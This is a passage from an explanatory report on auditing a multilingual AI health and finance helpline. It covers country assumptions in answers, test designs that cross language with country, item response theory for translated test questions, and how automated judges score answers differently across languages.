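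In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages without naming a country. Asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, one model replied "911", which is correct in Mexico and the United States, but not in Spain, where the number is 112. Across the languages other than English, about half of all responses included the American answer, compared with the 26 percent expected because some countries share that answer. Usually the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, which is unhelpful but seldom dangerous. In 6.5 percent of responses, the American answer replaced the local one. Models also favoured large countries over small ones that share a language, so a Spanish test covering only Spain and Mexico could miss poor advice for people in Honduras or Bolivia.

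*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models in English and Chinese on 60 topics such as tax, pensions and unemployment insurance. Each prompt was a short phrase that named no country, and a bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each answer assumed. With no added instructions, American-made models assumed US rules in 29 percent of English answers and Chinese rules in 43 percent of Chinese answers. Most of their other answers were general or compared several countries.

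An instruction to answer directly and concisely made little difference. But when Wang and Suresh told all seven models to give only one answer, 74.5 percent of the English answers used US rules and 53.3 percent of the Chinese answers used China's. An operator who wants short, decisive replies may therefore get more unstated guesses about where the caller lives. The prompts were bare phrases such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", so the rates could be different for real questions, which often contain clues about location.

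Some systems also tailor their answers to the location of the internet connection. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), researchers asked an AI search service in Turkish about suppliers for freelancers. From an Istanbul connection, it named Turkish companies in all six runs and no German ones. From Berlin, it still answered in Turkish but mostly recommended German companies. That is probably right for a Turkish speaker who lives in Berlin, but an auditor testing the helpline from London may get answers that no caller in India would.

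### Crossing the language with the country

To separate the effects of language and place, the auditor has to vary each while holding the other fixed. Native experts first sort the points a good answer must cover into those that hold everywhere and those that depend on local rules. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) similarly divide knowledge into "universal" and "culturally-adaptive" and measure each separately, because training a model to treat languages more alike can spread knowledge between them but lose local detail.

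The auditor then writes each question in every language and adds a sentence stating the country, such as "I live in Mexico" or "my bank is in Spain". The experts need one set of reference answers for each country, which serves every language. A version with no country stated shows what the assistant assumes by itself. Which changes count as errors depends on what the auditor varied:

| What the auditor changes | Warning about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets | Screening age or deposit-insurance limit |
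|---|---|---|
| Language, with the same country stated | Any change in substance is an error | Any change in substance is an error |
| Country, in the same language | Any change in substance is an error | Keeping the first country's rule is an error if the rules differ |
| Language, with no country stated | Any change in substance is an error | Silently switching countries is an error, but asking where the caller lives is not |

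In every row, the assistant may change its tone, examples and brand names. The discordant-pair method works for comparisons between languages within one country, including financial ones, but it can't replace the reference answers. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of a model that offers a user from Mexico the American answer in every language.

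These invented scores show why the auditor needs every combination.

| Correct answers (%) | Caller lives in the United States | Caller lives in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Asks in English | 90 | 70 |
| Asks in Spanish | 86 | 66 |

Of the 24-point gap between English answers for Americans and Spanish answers for Mexicans, language accounts for 4 points and country for 20. An auditor who made only that comparison would probably blame the assistant's Spanish. The operator would do more good by giving the assistant Mexican guidelines and tax rules than by improving its Spanish.

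Differences between places can be large even within one language. For *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) built 731 pairs of patient cases from the US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors. Seven Gemini models followed the guidance 11.1 points more often on the US versions. Some answers used British terms, such as the emergency number 999, but applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. Giving the models the right edition cut the gap to 5.4 points, but their answers were worse with the wrong edition than with none. Gemini models also wrote and graded the cases, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

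Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, varied both language and place. Wong described a 38-year-old patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times per condition. The patient had a two-week headache that painkillers did not relieve, along with blurred vision and morning nausea. Wong counted how often the model recommended an emergency room instead of an ordinary appointment.

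| Language of the message | No country stated (%) | United States stated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30 | 40 |
| Arabic | 30 | 90 |
| Chinese | 20 | 97 |
| Spanish | 13 | 70 |
| Hindi | 0 | 73 |
| Japanese | 0 | 47 |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo cut the emergency-room rate to 7 percent, and placing the patient in Mumbai cut it to zero. Wong concludes that the model infers the country from the language and gives advice that matches that country's habits, and recommends specifying the patient's location.

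That explains only part of the pattern. If language mattered only as a clue to the country, the rates should have converged once every message named the United States, but their range widened from 30 points to 57. The difference between English and Chinese in the right-hand column is far too large to be chance. By the standard in the table of errors, it is a fault, because the patient, the symptoms and the country are all the same. Stating the country may therefore get the assistant to apply the right rules without making its advice equal across languages.

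The experiment tested one model on one set of symptoms, and nobody independently checked that the six messages were equivalent. Wong also didn't ask doctors to judge the advice, so it is unclear which rates are too high or too low. The experts who sort the points would have to separate how soon patients need care, which depends on the illness, from where they should get it, which depends on the health system. A clinic may be the right place to go in Japan, but a patient who might have dangerous pressure in the skull can't wait three weeks for an appointment in any country.

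### Other ways language changes the advice

The language of a question can affect the quality of the answer as well as the choice of country. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, based on real chatbot conversations but without cultural clues. Five small and medium-sized models answered each request ten times in English, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili. An automated judge rated the answers out of 5, and those in Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili consistently scored lower than those in the other three languages.

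To test whether the judge scored answers lower just for being in Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, which suggests that the Hindi advice was weaker. They then translated all the non-English answers into English and asked a judge which culture each reflected. It usually picked a culture associated with the original language, even though the questions were culturally neutral.

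Jain and Chopra conclude that the change in cultural context affects the quality of the answer. Their advice experiment shows that the two occur together, but a model bad at Swahili could give poor answers and African examples for separate reasons. They did find that language affects factual recall. When they asked Qwen3-14B more than 750 translated questions about customs in 29 regions, its accuracy for a given country varied with the language. Adding random text to the questions did not produce comparable variation. For the helpline, an Indian example in a Hindi answer is harmless, and perhaps helpful, as long as an English-speaking caller in India gets equally good advice.

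Another problem for assistants that look things up is that their sources may disagree. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, built a test called WALDO from about 12,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. They gave each of eight models two articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and asked the same question in both languages. They chose facts too recent for the models to have learned in training.

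When only the non-English article contained the fact, the five larger models found it about equally often whichever language the question was in. Three smaller open models found it 12 to 18 points less often when asked in English. Ki and colleagues then planted a conflicting name, date or number in the English article. On average, the models gave the non-English article's version 55.7 points more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English. When the two versions were swapped between the articles, the models still tended to give the version from the article in the user's language.

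Ki and colleagues tested encyclopaedia facts, not advice, and the articles gave no good reason to trust one version over the other. An assistant in that situation can reasonably rely on the source that the user can read and check, but it should also mention the disagreement. If an old Hindi leaflet contradicts a newer English guideline, the helpline's assistant might give Hindi-speaking callers the outdated advice even though it has the correct document too. The auditor can test for this by supplying both documents, with their dates, and asking the same question in each language.

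Further training cut the preference in the three smaller models from about 60 points to less than 5, but the method relied on the researchers knowing which version was the original. An operator would need experts to decide which documents are right before training an assistant this way.

### What evidence from users could decide

A trial could help with choices that knowledgeable people still disagree about, such as whether to discuss sex indirectly, involve the family or start from a home remedy that the patient already trusts. Bui and colleagues found no study that tested whether patients are better served by keeping advice the same across languages or by adapting it. No trial is needed to decide whether a Hindi-speaking caller should hear about a drug interaction, or which country's deposit insurance covers an account.

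The closest evidence comes from psychotherapy. *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques Adapted by AI* (2026) cites research on refugees and migrants in which culturally adapted treatment had slightly larger effects and fewer dropouts than unadapted treatment. This gives some support to adaptation, but therapy lasts much longer than a chatbot reply, and the treatment was adapted to the person's culture, which a chatbot can infer only roughly from the language of a message.

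Research on health chatbots has mostly judged the chatbots' answers. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026) found this pattern among 16 studies of preventive care and recovery after treatment. The few results on prevention from participants were mixed. One small, short exercise programme improved people's health, but AI-written corrections of false beliefs about vaccines sometimes backfired among people with strong pseudoscientific beliefs. Because a factually correct answer can fail to help the person who reads it, there is reason to measure what users do as well as what the assistant tells them.

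*Directional AI Advice* (2026) shows that a suitable trial is feasible. A hospital with mostly rural patients sent a health chatbot link to a random selection of those who had booked an appointment, and researchers matched their use of the chatbot to clinical records. The helpline could similarly randomly assign callers within each language to one of two versions of the assistant. Both would give the same drug warnings and apply the same Indian rules, but only one would adapt its explanations and suggestions to local custom. Researchers would then check whether callers understood the advice, avoided the dangerous drug combination and got care in time. If adaptation helped Hindi-speaking and English-speaking callers equally, the operator should offer it in both languages.

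## Whether a translated question is as hard as the original

Even when everyone agrees on the right answer, an assistant can score lower in Hindi because the Hindi question is harder than the English one. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found that faults in a test can produce most of the gap in scores between languages. They tested 11 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school arithmetic problems that professionals had translated into ten languages. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 97.6 percent in English but only 80 percent in French, which is odd because there is so much French text online.

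More than half of that 17.6-point gap came from the scoring software. It used English number formats, so it read a French "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. Fixing this raised the French score to 90 percent. Peter and colleagues then corrected the questions, and the gap shrank to 1.2 points, or three questions. Some small mistranslations had changed the correct answer. A German question about how many girls were *not* in the scouts was missing the "not", and another question said "5 times less" instead of "5 less".

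These repairs may have narrowed the gap slightly too much. Peter and colleagues looked for faults mainly in questions that most of the strong models had failed, then retranslated or reworded those questions until models could solve them. They would have done the same to a Telugu question that was correctly translated but too hard for the models. Some weaker models still had gaps afterwards, such as GPT-5 Nano, which scored 97.6 percent in English and 90 percent in Telugu.

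### Separating the question from the model

Exam designers use *item response models* to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after Georg Rasch, who presented it in 1960:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference, θ − b, into the probability of a correct answer, which is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty.

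Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and the English question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets has a difficulty of 0. The chance of a correct answer is σ(1), or 73 percent. If a clumsy translation raises the difficulty to 0.8, the chance falls to σ(0.2), or 55 percent, even though the model's ability is still 1.

The same translation would lower a stronger model's score much less. For a model with an ability of 4, the chance of a correct answer falls only from 98 to 96 percent. An auditor who tries a translated test on the best available model may therefore see nothing wrong with it, then find a large "language gap" in the cheaper model that the helpline uses.

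One extension of the model multiplies θ − b by a *discrimination* value, which measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Another also allows for lucky guesses.

The helpline's auditor can't estimate how hard a question is from the assistant's answers alone, because a wrong answer could mean either that the question is hard or that the assistant is weak. To estimate difficulty, the auditor needs many models to answer the same questions.

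### Finding the questions that shift

Once the auditor has those answers, they can look for *differential item functioning*, where a question is harder or easier in one language than the overall difference between the languages explains. They estimate each question's difficulty separately in English and Hindi, setting the models' average ability to zero each time. So if the models do worse in Hindi overall, the Hindi difficulties all come out higher.

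To remove that overall shift, the auditor picks *anchor questions*, which they believe kept their relative difficulty in translation, and subtracts the anchors' average shift from every other question's. These figures are invented:

| Question | Difficulty in English | Difficulty in Hindi | Shift | Shift after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor questions (average) | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
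| Interest on a three-year deposit | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Relative to the anchor questions, the deposit question did not change in difficulty, while the ibuprofen question became 0.8 harder. If the standard error of that 0.8 is 0.3, a shift this large would arise by chance slightly less than 1 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.008).

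A p-value of 0.008 may not be enough to flag the ibuprofen question, because an auditor who tests 200 questions at the usual 5 percent level should expect about ten false alarms even if no question's difficulty has shifted. The usual remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth with a threshold of 0.05 × k ÷ 200, and flags every question up to the last one at or below its threshold. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the flags should then be false. The ibuprofen question would be flagged if at least 32 of the 200 questions had p-values of 0.008 or less.

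Researchers developed these methods for tests taken by people, and used them to find many questions in translated school and aptitude tests whose difficulty had changed. In *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items* (1999), Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci studied questions from Israel's university entrance exam that testers had translated from Hebrew into Russian. They compared examinees with similar overall scores and found that about 34 percent of the questions, including 65 percent of the analogies, were not equally hard in both languages. Translators traced the differences to four causes: a word was more familiar in one language, the translation had changed the content, the format had changed, or the topic suited one culture better.

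Even a correct translation can change how familiar a word is. *Navigating Multi-Language Assessments* (Badham, Oliveri and Sireci, 2025) gives the example of "crescent moon" in a science test. "Crescent" is a fairly rare word in English, but the French word, *croissant*, is also the name of a pastry. A translation can also add a clue. *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews* (Gierl, Rogers and Klinger, 1999) describes an English question that asked where a bird with webbed feet was most likely to live. The Swedish version said "swimming feet", which gave away the answer.

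### A hundred models as test-takers

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied these methods to language models from a public leaderboard. They gave 102 models the MGSM arithmetic problems in 11 languages. They also tested 103 models on 400 questions in seven languages from Global MMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam that includes medicine and business. All the models were open and had fewer than 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they were much smaller than the leading systems.

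Questions that were hard in one language tended to be hard in the others. Dhar and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which is near 0 when the rankings of questions in different languages agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 when they are identical. For difficulty, W was 0.54 on the arithmetic problems and between 0.51 and 0.66 in the six subject areas of Global MMLU. The rankings agreed less on discrimination, which is how well a question separates strong models from weak ones. There, W was 0.19 on arithmetic and between 0.13 and 0.32 on Global MMLU. An auditor who wants a shorter test should therefore be wary of translating only the questions that discriminate best in English.

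Dhar and colleagues compared each language with English to find which questions had shifted in difficulty. Their anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They flagged an average of 48 percent of the remaining arithmetic problems, ranging from 34 to 63 percent depending on the language. On Global MMLU the average was 32 percent, from 21 percent in Spanish to 69 percent in Swahili. Across both tests, a flagged question's chance of a correct answer changed by about 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty.

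| Global MMLU subject | Questions flagged (%) | Average size of shift, all tested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 23.5 | 1.19 |
| Medicine | 25.9 | 1.44 |
| Other | 28.2 | 1.25 |
| Business | 32.6 | 1.84 |
| Social sciences | 35.3 | 1.62 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 45.1 | 1.66 |

About a quarter of the medical questions and a third of the business questions were therefore relatively harder or easier than in English. The difference between the two subjects would be only three or four questions per language, since an average subject has about 50 tested questions (400 questions spread over six subjects, with a quarter set aside as anchors). These were also exam questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about a caller's question about a fixed deposit.

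Dhar and colleagues conclude that scientific questions keep their difficulty best in translation, yet science, technology and mathematics had the most flags. They base this conclusion on rankings, which can stay similar even when the differences in difficulty between questions change a lot. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that technical questions are safe to translate without checking.

The flag rates may also be too high. Many small open models are variants of a few originals, so a hundred of them provide less independent evidence than a hundred students would. Dhar and colleagues also appear to have used the original questions, so part of the arithmetic figure probably comes from faults like those Peter and colleagues corrected.

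In Swahili, some flags may come from the models' poor command of the language. For example, models might answer two four-option questions correctly 90 and 40 percent of the time in English. If they can't read Swahili and have to guess, they will get each right about 25 percent of the time. On the Rasch scale, the easy question has become 3.3 logits harder and the hard one only 0.7 logits harder. The test could flag either or both, depending on the anchors, even if both translations were perfect.

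### What the scores cannot settle

In the helpline example, the auditor subtracted 0.5 from every shift because the anchors were that much harder in Hindi. There are two ways to explain that 0.5. The models may be less able in Hindi, or all the Hindi questions may be harder. The Rasch model gives the same probability either way:

σ((θ − 0.5) − b) = σ(θ − (b + 0.5))

Testing more questions or more models would not show whether the translated questions are harder or the models are worse in that language, because both explanations would predict the new answers equally well. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, explain that test scores show only how hard questions are relative to one another within each group of test-takers. If a translator put every medical question into stiff textbook Hindi that made them all harder by the same amount, no question would stand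 out and the auditor would flag none.

Giving the same models both versions doesn't show whether the questions are equally hard, because a model's ability in Hindi may differ from its ability in English, and that difference is what the auditor wants to measure. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that matching on ability is not well defined in this setting. Exam designers have a similar problem when they test bilingual students, because they have to assume the students are about equally proficient in both languages. Cascallar and Dorans (2003), in *Linking Scores from Tests of Similar Content Given in Different Languages*, compared a Spanish admissions test with the American SAT and used a separate measure of language proficiency to decide who counted as bilingual.

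The choice of anchors can also change the result. Bechger and colleagues imagine two groups of pupils answering three arithmetic questions. The gap in difficulty between the second and third questions is the same in both groups, but the first question's difficulty relative to them differs. Using the first question as the anchor fits the data as well as using the other two, but half of the second group passes under one choice and only about 10 percent under the other. Dhar and colleagues chose their anchors using the same answers they were testing. Badham and colleagues repeat an earlier criticism that justifying anchors in this way is "somewhat circular".

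One solution is to translate questions in both directions. In the 1970s, testers linking the SAT to its Spanish-language counterpart translated one set of questions from English into Spanish and another from Spanish into English. Angoff and Cook later replicated much of that work in *Equating the Scores of the Prueba de Aptitud Academica* (1988).

The helpline's auditor could adapt the design by having native experts write half the questions in Hindi. If translation makes a question harder by the same amount in either direction, then

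gap on questions written in English = real gap + cost of translation

gap on questions written in Hindi = real gap − cost of translation

Suppose the assistant scores 9 points higher in English on the first set and 3 points higher on the second. The real gap is the average, 6 points, and translation lowers scores by 3 points. This calculation works only if the real gap is the same on both sets, so the experts should match the sets by topic. It also fails if translators are better in one direction than the other, which is likely when they do most of their medical reading in English.

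### What native reviewers add

A flag marks a question with unusual results, but someone who knows the language and the subject has to find the cause. Gierl and colleagues distinguish *item bias*, a fault in the question, from *item impact*, a real difference in what the test-takers know. If the Hindi version of the ibuprofen question accidentally asks about tablets that raise blood pressure, the question is at fault. If the Hindi is clear and correct but the models still call the combination safe, they are failing to use medical knowledge in Hindi that they can use in English, which is the kind of failure the audit is meant to find.

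Reviewers often can't find a translation fault in a flagged question. Gierl and colleagues compared the results of English- and French-speaking pupils on Canadian tests for 11- and 12-year-olds, and flagged seven mathematics questions and 26 social studies questions. Three reviewers found translation differences in only two of the mathematics questions and six of the social studies questions. For some of the other 25, the difference in results may reflect what the pupils had learned. But the reviewers may also have missed some bad French, because they compared the English originals with back-translations, which can hide faults.

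When reviewers find a cause, rewriting the question usually helps. In *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items* (Allalouf, 2018), a panel revised 37 flagged questions from the Israeli exam and testers gave them to examinees again. The shift in difficulty shrank for 27 questions, significantly for 12 of them, and grew for eight. Some of the improvement may be luck, because questions chosen for unusually large shifts tend to show smaller ones on a retest even without revision.

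Reviewers should also read the anchors and a sample of the other unflagged questions, without knowing which are which. If a translator makes every question stiffer, none will be flagged, and models can sometimes guess what a mistranslated question was meant to say. In one German MGSM problem, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but most models worked out the intended day. Peter and colleagues found the error only by reading the question.

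Deleting every flagged question without review can hide real gaps in the assistant's performance between languages. Suppose the helpline's test has 200 questions and the auditor flags 40. Native experts find that ten are mistranslated and the other 30 are sound questions about medicines, on which the assistant really does worse in Hindi.

| What the auditor does | Correct in English (%) | Correct in Hindi (%) | Gap (points) |
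|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 200 questions unchanged | 90 | 83 | 7 |
| Deletes all 40 flagged questions | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Deletes only the ten mistranslated questions | 90 | 85.8 | 4.2 |
| Corrects the ten and asks them again | 90 | 85.5 | 4.5 |

Deleting all 40 questions makes the assistant look equally good in both languages, because it removes the ones on which Hindi-speaking callers get worse answers. Keeping all 40 unchanged overstates the gap, because some are faulty. Correcting the faulty questions is the best option because it also keeps their topics in the test.

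How testers treat flagged questions can change the results. Badham and colleagues describe a study in which bilingual pupils in Malaysia took a 40-question mathematics test in English and Malay, and seven questions were flagged. The scores needed a 2-point adjustment between languages when the anchors included those seven, but only a 1-point adjustment when they didn't. Badham and colleagues take this as a reason to screen questions before linking scores. For the helpline, the auditor should publish the gap with and without the flagged questions, and the reviewers' reason for each question they removed.

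## Whether automated judges score all languages alike

A panel of doctors can mark the assistant's answers, but it is slow and expensive, and the auditor would have to pay it again whenever the operator changed the model. An automated judge takes minutes, costs little, and can mark answers in languages for which qualified raters are very hard to find. *HealMed* used one to rate its Zulu replies. But an automated judge makes mistakes, and if those mistakes differ between languages, the auditor may take them for a difference in the assistant.

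### How a judge can hide a gap or create one

Suppose an assistant gives good answers to 85 percent of questions in English and 70 percent in Swahili. A judge passes 95 percent of the good answers in both languages. It also wrongly passes 10 percent of the bad English answers and 60 percent of the bad Swahili ones, perhaps because it reads Swahili too poorly to notice what is wrong with them. With 2,000 answers in each language, the judge's marks come out like this:

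| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 1,700 | 1,400 |
| Good answers the judge passes | 1,615 | 1,330 |
| Bad answers | 300 | 600 |
| Bad answers the judge passes | 30 | 360 |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 82% | 85% |

The assistant is 15 points better in English, but the judge puts Swahili 2 points ahead.

A judge can also produce a gap where none exists. Suppose 80 percent of answers are good in each language, and the judge passes 10 percent of the bad ones in each. If it passes 95 percent of good English answers but only 80 percent of good Swahili ones, it will pass 78 percent of English answers overall and 66 percent of Swahili ones.

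### Correcting the scores with a native-rated sample

An auditor who knows how often the judge passes good and bad answers can work back to the true figure:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate − share of bad answers passed) ÷ (share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed)

For Swahili this is (0.845 − 0.60) ÷ (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.70, and for English (0.8225 − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.85. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it.

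To find the two shares, native experts have to rate a sample of the answers that the judge has marked in each language. Correcting the Swahili score with the judge's English error rates would give 87.6 percent, which is even further from the truth than the uncorrected 84.5 percent.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same danger in comparisons between models. On biology exam questions, correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Researchers sometimes have to assume constant error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 rated examples to correct a judge's labels on 65,704 pairs, and names this assumption as a limitation.

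The formula also magnifies chance errors because it divides by the difference between the two shares. That difference is 0.85 in English but only 0.35 in Swahili, so an error of 1 point in the reported Swahili score becomes an error of nearly 3 points. The table shows the 95 percent margins of error, in percentage points, for the invented example if native experts rate 200 randomly chosen answers in each language.

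| Method | English | Swahili | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' 200 ratings alone | ±4.9 | ±6.4 | ±8.1 |
| Judge's 2,000 marks, corrected by the formula | ±4.3 | ±13.6 | ±14.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.2 | ±5.8 | ±6.6 |

For Swahili, the auditor would do better to report the experts' pass rate alone than to use the formula. Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula gives a better estimate than human ratings alone. Their result implies that, for the formula to be the better choice, a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than 85 percent of the time, or about 91 percent if the assistant's true pass rate is 85 percent. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark.

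*Prediction-powered inference*, the method in the last row, starts from the experts' ratings and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + weight × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the experts pass 68 percent of the Swahili sample. The judge passes 82 percent of the same sample but 84.5 percent of all the answers, which suggests that the sampled answers were slightly worse than average. Multiplying this 2.5-point difference by a weight of 0.51 and adding the result to the experts' figure gives an estimate of 69.3 percent. The weight depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the experts', and is about 0.67 for English here. If the judge is useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the experts' own figure. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed much better than the formula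 when the judge was poor.

Its weakness is that the experts must rate a random sample of the answers under audit. Lee and colleagues show that the basic version, with a weight of 1, becomes biased if the share of good answers in the sample differs from the share in the answers under audit, as it might if the auditor reused ratings of last year's model. The formula still works then, provided the judge's error rates have not changed. Since Fiedler found that they can change from one model to another, it is safest to collect new ratings for each language and each new model. Both methods only correct the judge's scores to match the experts', so if the Hindi panel is lenient, the corrected Hindi score will be too high.

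### What ten languages revealed about one judge

Government AI institutes and offices in eight countries and the European Union made the most detailed comparison of a judge with native speakers, reported in Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts, more than 6,000 of them newly translated, were mostly requests for help with things like crime, privacy violations or breaking copyright. A third model and human annotators both judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

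The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9 percent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean. They disagreed on 5 percent or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili.

These figures do not show that the judge is better at scoring Swahili than Japanese, because some languages had only part of the prompts and the annotators differed in strictness. The models also often replied in English, as one did for more than 75 percent of Telugu prompts, so the judge was not always scoring text in the language under test.

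An overall disagreement rate also does not show which way the judge errs. The Japanese team published enough detail to work this out for one set of 400 prompts.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the annotators found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, replies the judge passed | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable replies the judge failed | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate according to the annotators | 79.8% | 92.5% |
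| Pass rate according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

The judge wrongly passed 49 percent of one model's bad replies and 63 percent of the other's, so the 60 percent in the invented Swahili example is realistic. It also shrank the second model's lead from 12.8 points to 7.5. The real error rates may be higher, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts and may have been swayed by them.

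The judge and the annotators disagreed most often about replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge tended to pass. A judge with the same weakness might pass a helpline answer that tells the caller to ask a doctor and then states a dangerous dose. In Malay, the judge also missed invented details, such as a button that does not exist.

The judge missed refusals that did not come at the start of a response. English refusals usually began with words like "I cannot", but Farsi ones often began with an explanation, so an auditor relying on the judge would conclude that the assistant refused less often in Farsi. In another case, the models wrote ballads about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The judge accepted the English one, whose hero was called Caleb, but rejected the Farsi one, whose hero had an Afghan name, for endorsing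 illegal weapons.

The translations also caused problems. An English prompt about forging handwriting became a Malay prompt about copying it, which sounds harmless. Another prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone pirate T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", but it couldn't do so in Cantonese because the annotator assessed replies under Canadian law, where Eliot's poems are out of copyright. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

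They advise hiding the judge's verdicts from annotators, using several annotators per language and allowing more than two labels. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and one sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. In Telugu, many replies counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. A test of an advice line needs a separate category for irrelevant answers, or an assistant that produces nonsense in Telugu will look safe.

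### The same answers in different languages

When a judge scores equivalent answers in many languages, differences between the replies no longer complicate the comparison, as they did for the institutes. Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges this way across 25 languages in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using answers already known to be correct. They report that the judges' agreement across languages, after allowing for chance, averaged only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect.

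The correction for chance makes the judges look more erratic than they were. GPT-3.5 passed 98 percent of the answers on a reading test, yet its agreement score was 0.14. When a judge passes almost everything, the correction is large, so a few mismatches pull the score down towards zero. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) describe the same effect in their data in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*.

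The share of correct answers that the judges passed is easier to interpret. GPT-4o passed 92 percent of answers on the reading test, 85 percent in mathematics and 66 percent of summaries. Some of the rejections in mathematics may have been justified, since the problems came from MGSM, which contains mistranslations. Because every answer was supposed to be correct, the study cannot show how often judges pass bad answers, the error that hid the gap in the Swahili example.

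In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed seven judges a right and a wrong answer to the same exam question, both in the same language, and asked which was better. Across the 15 languages tested, the judges did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba, where some were close to guessing. The gaps were smallest in mathematics and engineering and among the largest in business and economics, so a judge that can check interest calculations in Swahili may still be poor at assessing advice about a loan. The judges were not given the right answer, so an auditor who provides one might see smaller gaps.

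*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, could tell good answers from damaged copies in several languages. Software made the copies by cutting off the ending, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names or repeating sentences as padding. The model judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. It chose the original 82 percent of the time in English, 84 percent in Hindi, 77 percent in Arabic and 66 percent in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 48 percent of the pairs.

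The Hindi figure hides the judge's weakness for padded answers. The judge preferred the padded answer in 10 of the 40 Hindi comparisons designed to test this (25 percent) and 3 of the 40 English ones (7.5 percent). These counts are small, and all the tests in each language used the same ten original answers. The damage may also have been easier to spot in some languages than in others, because part of the software finds names by looking for capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have.

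The auditor could apply this idea to the helpline by deleting the warning about blood-pressure tablets from answers that doctors have approved, then counting how often the judge still passes them in each form of the language. This would expose a serious weakness in the judge before anyone pays for a panel. But the auditor should not put the results into the correction formula, because the assistant's real mistakes may be harder to notice than a missing warning.

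Few researchers check their judges in every language they test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, found 650 papers on automated judges in a large archive of language-technology research, but only 33 used a judge to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of these relied on a single judge, and many trusted its verdicts too much. The survey, which ends with a checklist for researchers, examined whether studies validated the judge in the languages they tested, whether humans directly checked the low-resource languages, and whether the results depended on one general-purpose model. An auditor could check the same things when a vendor claims equal quality across languages.

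### Whether the cheaper remedies work

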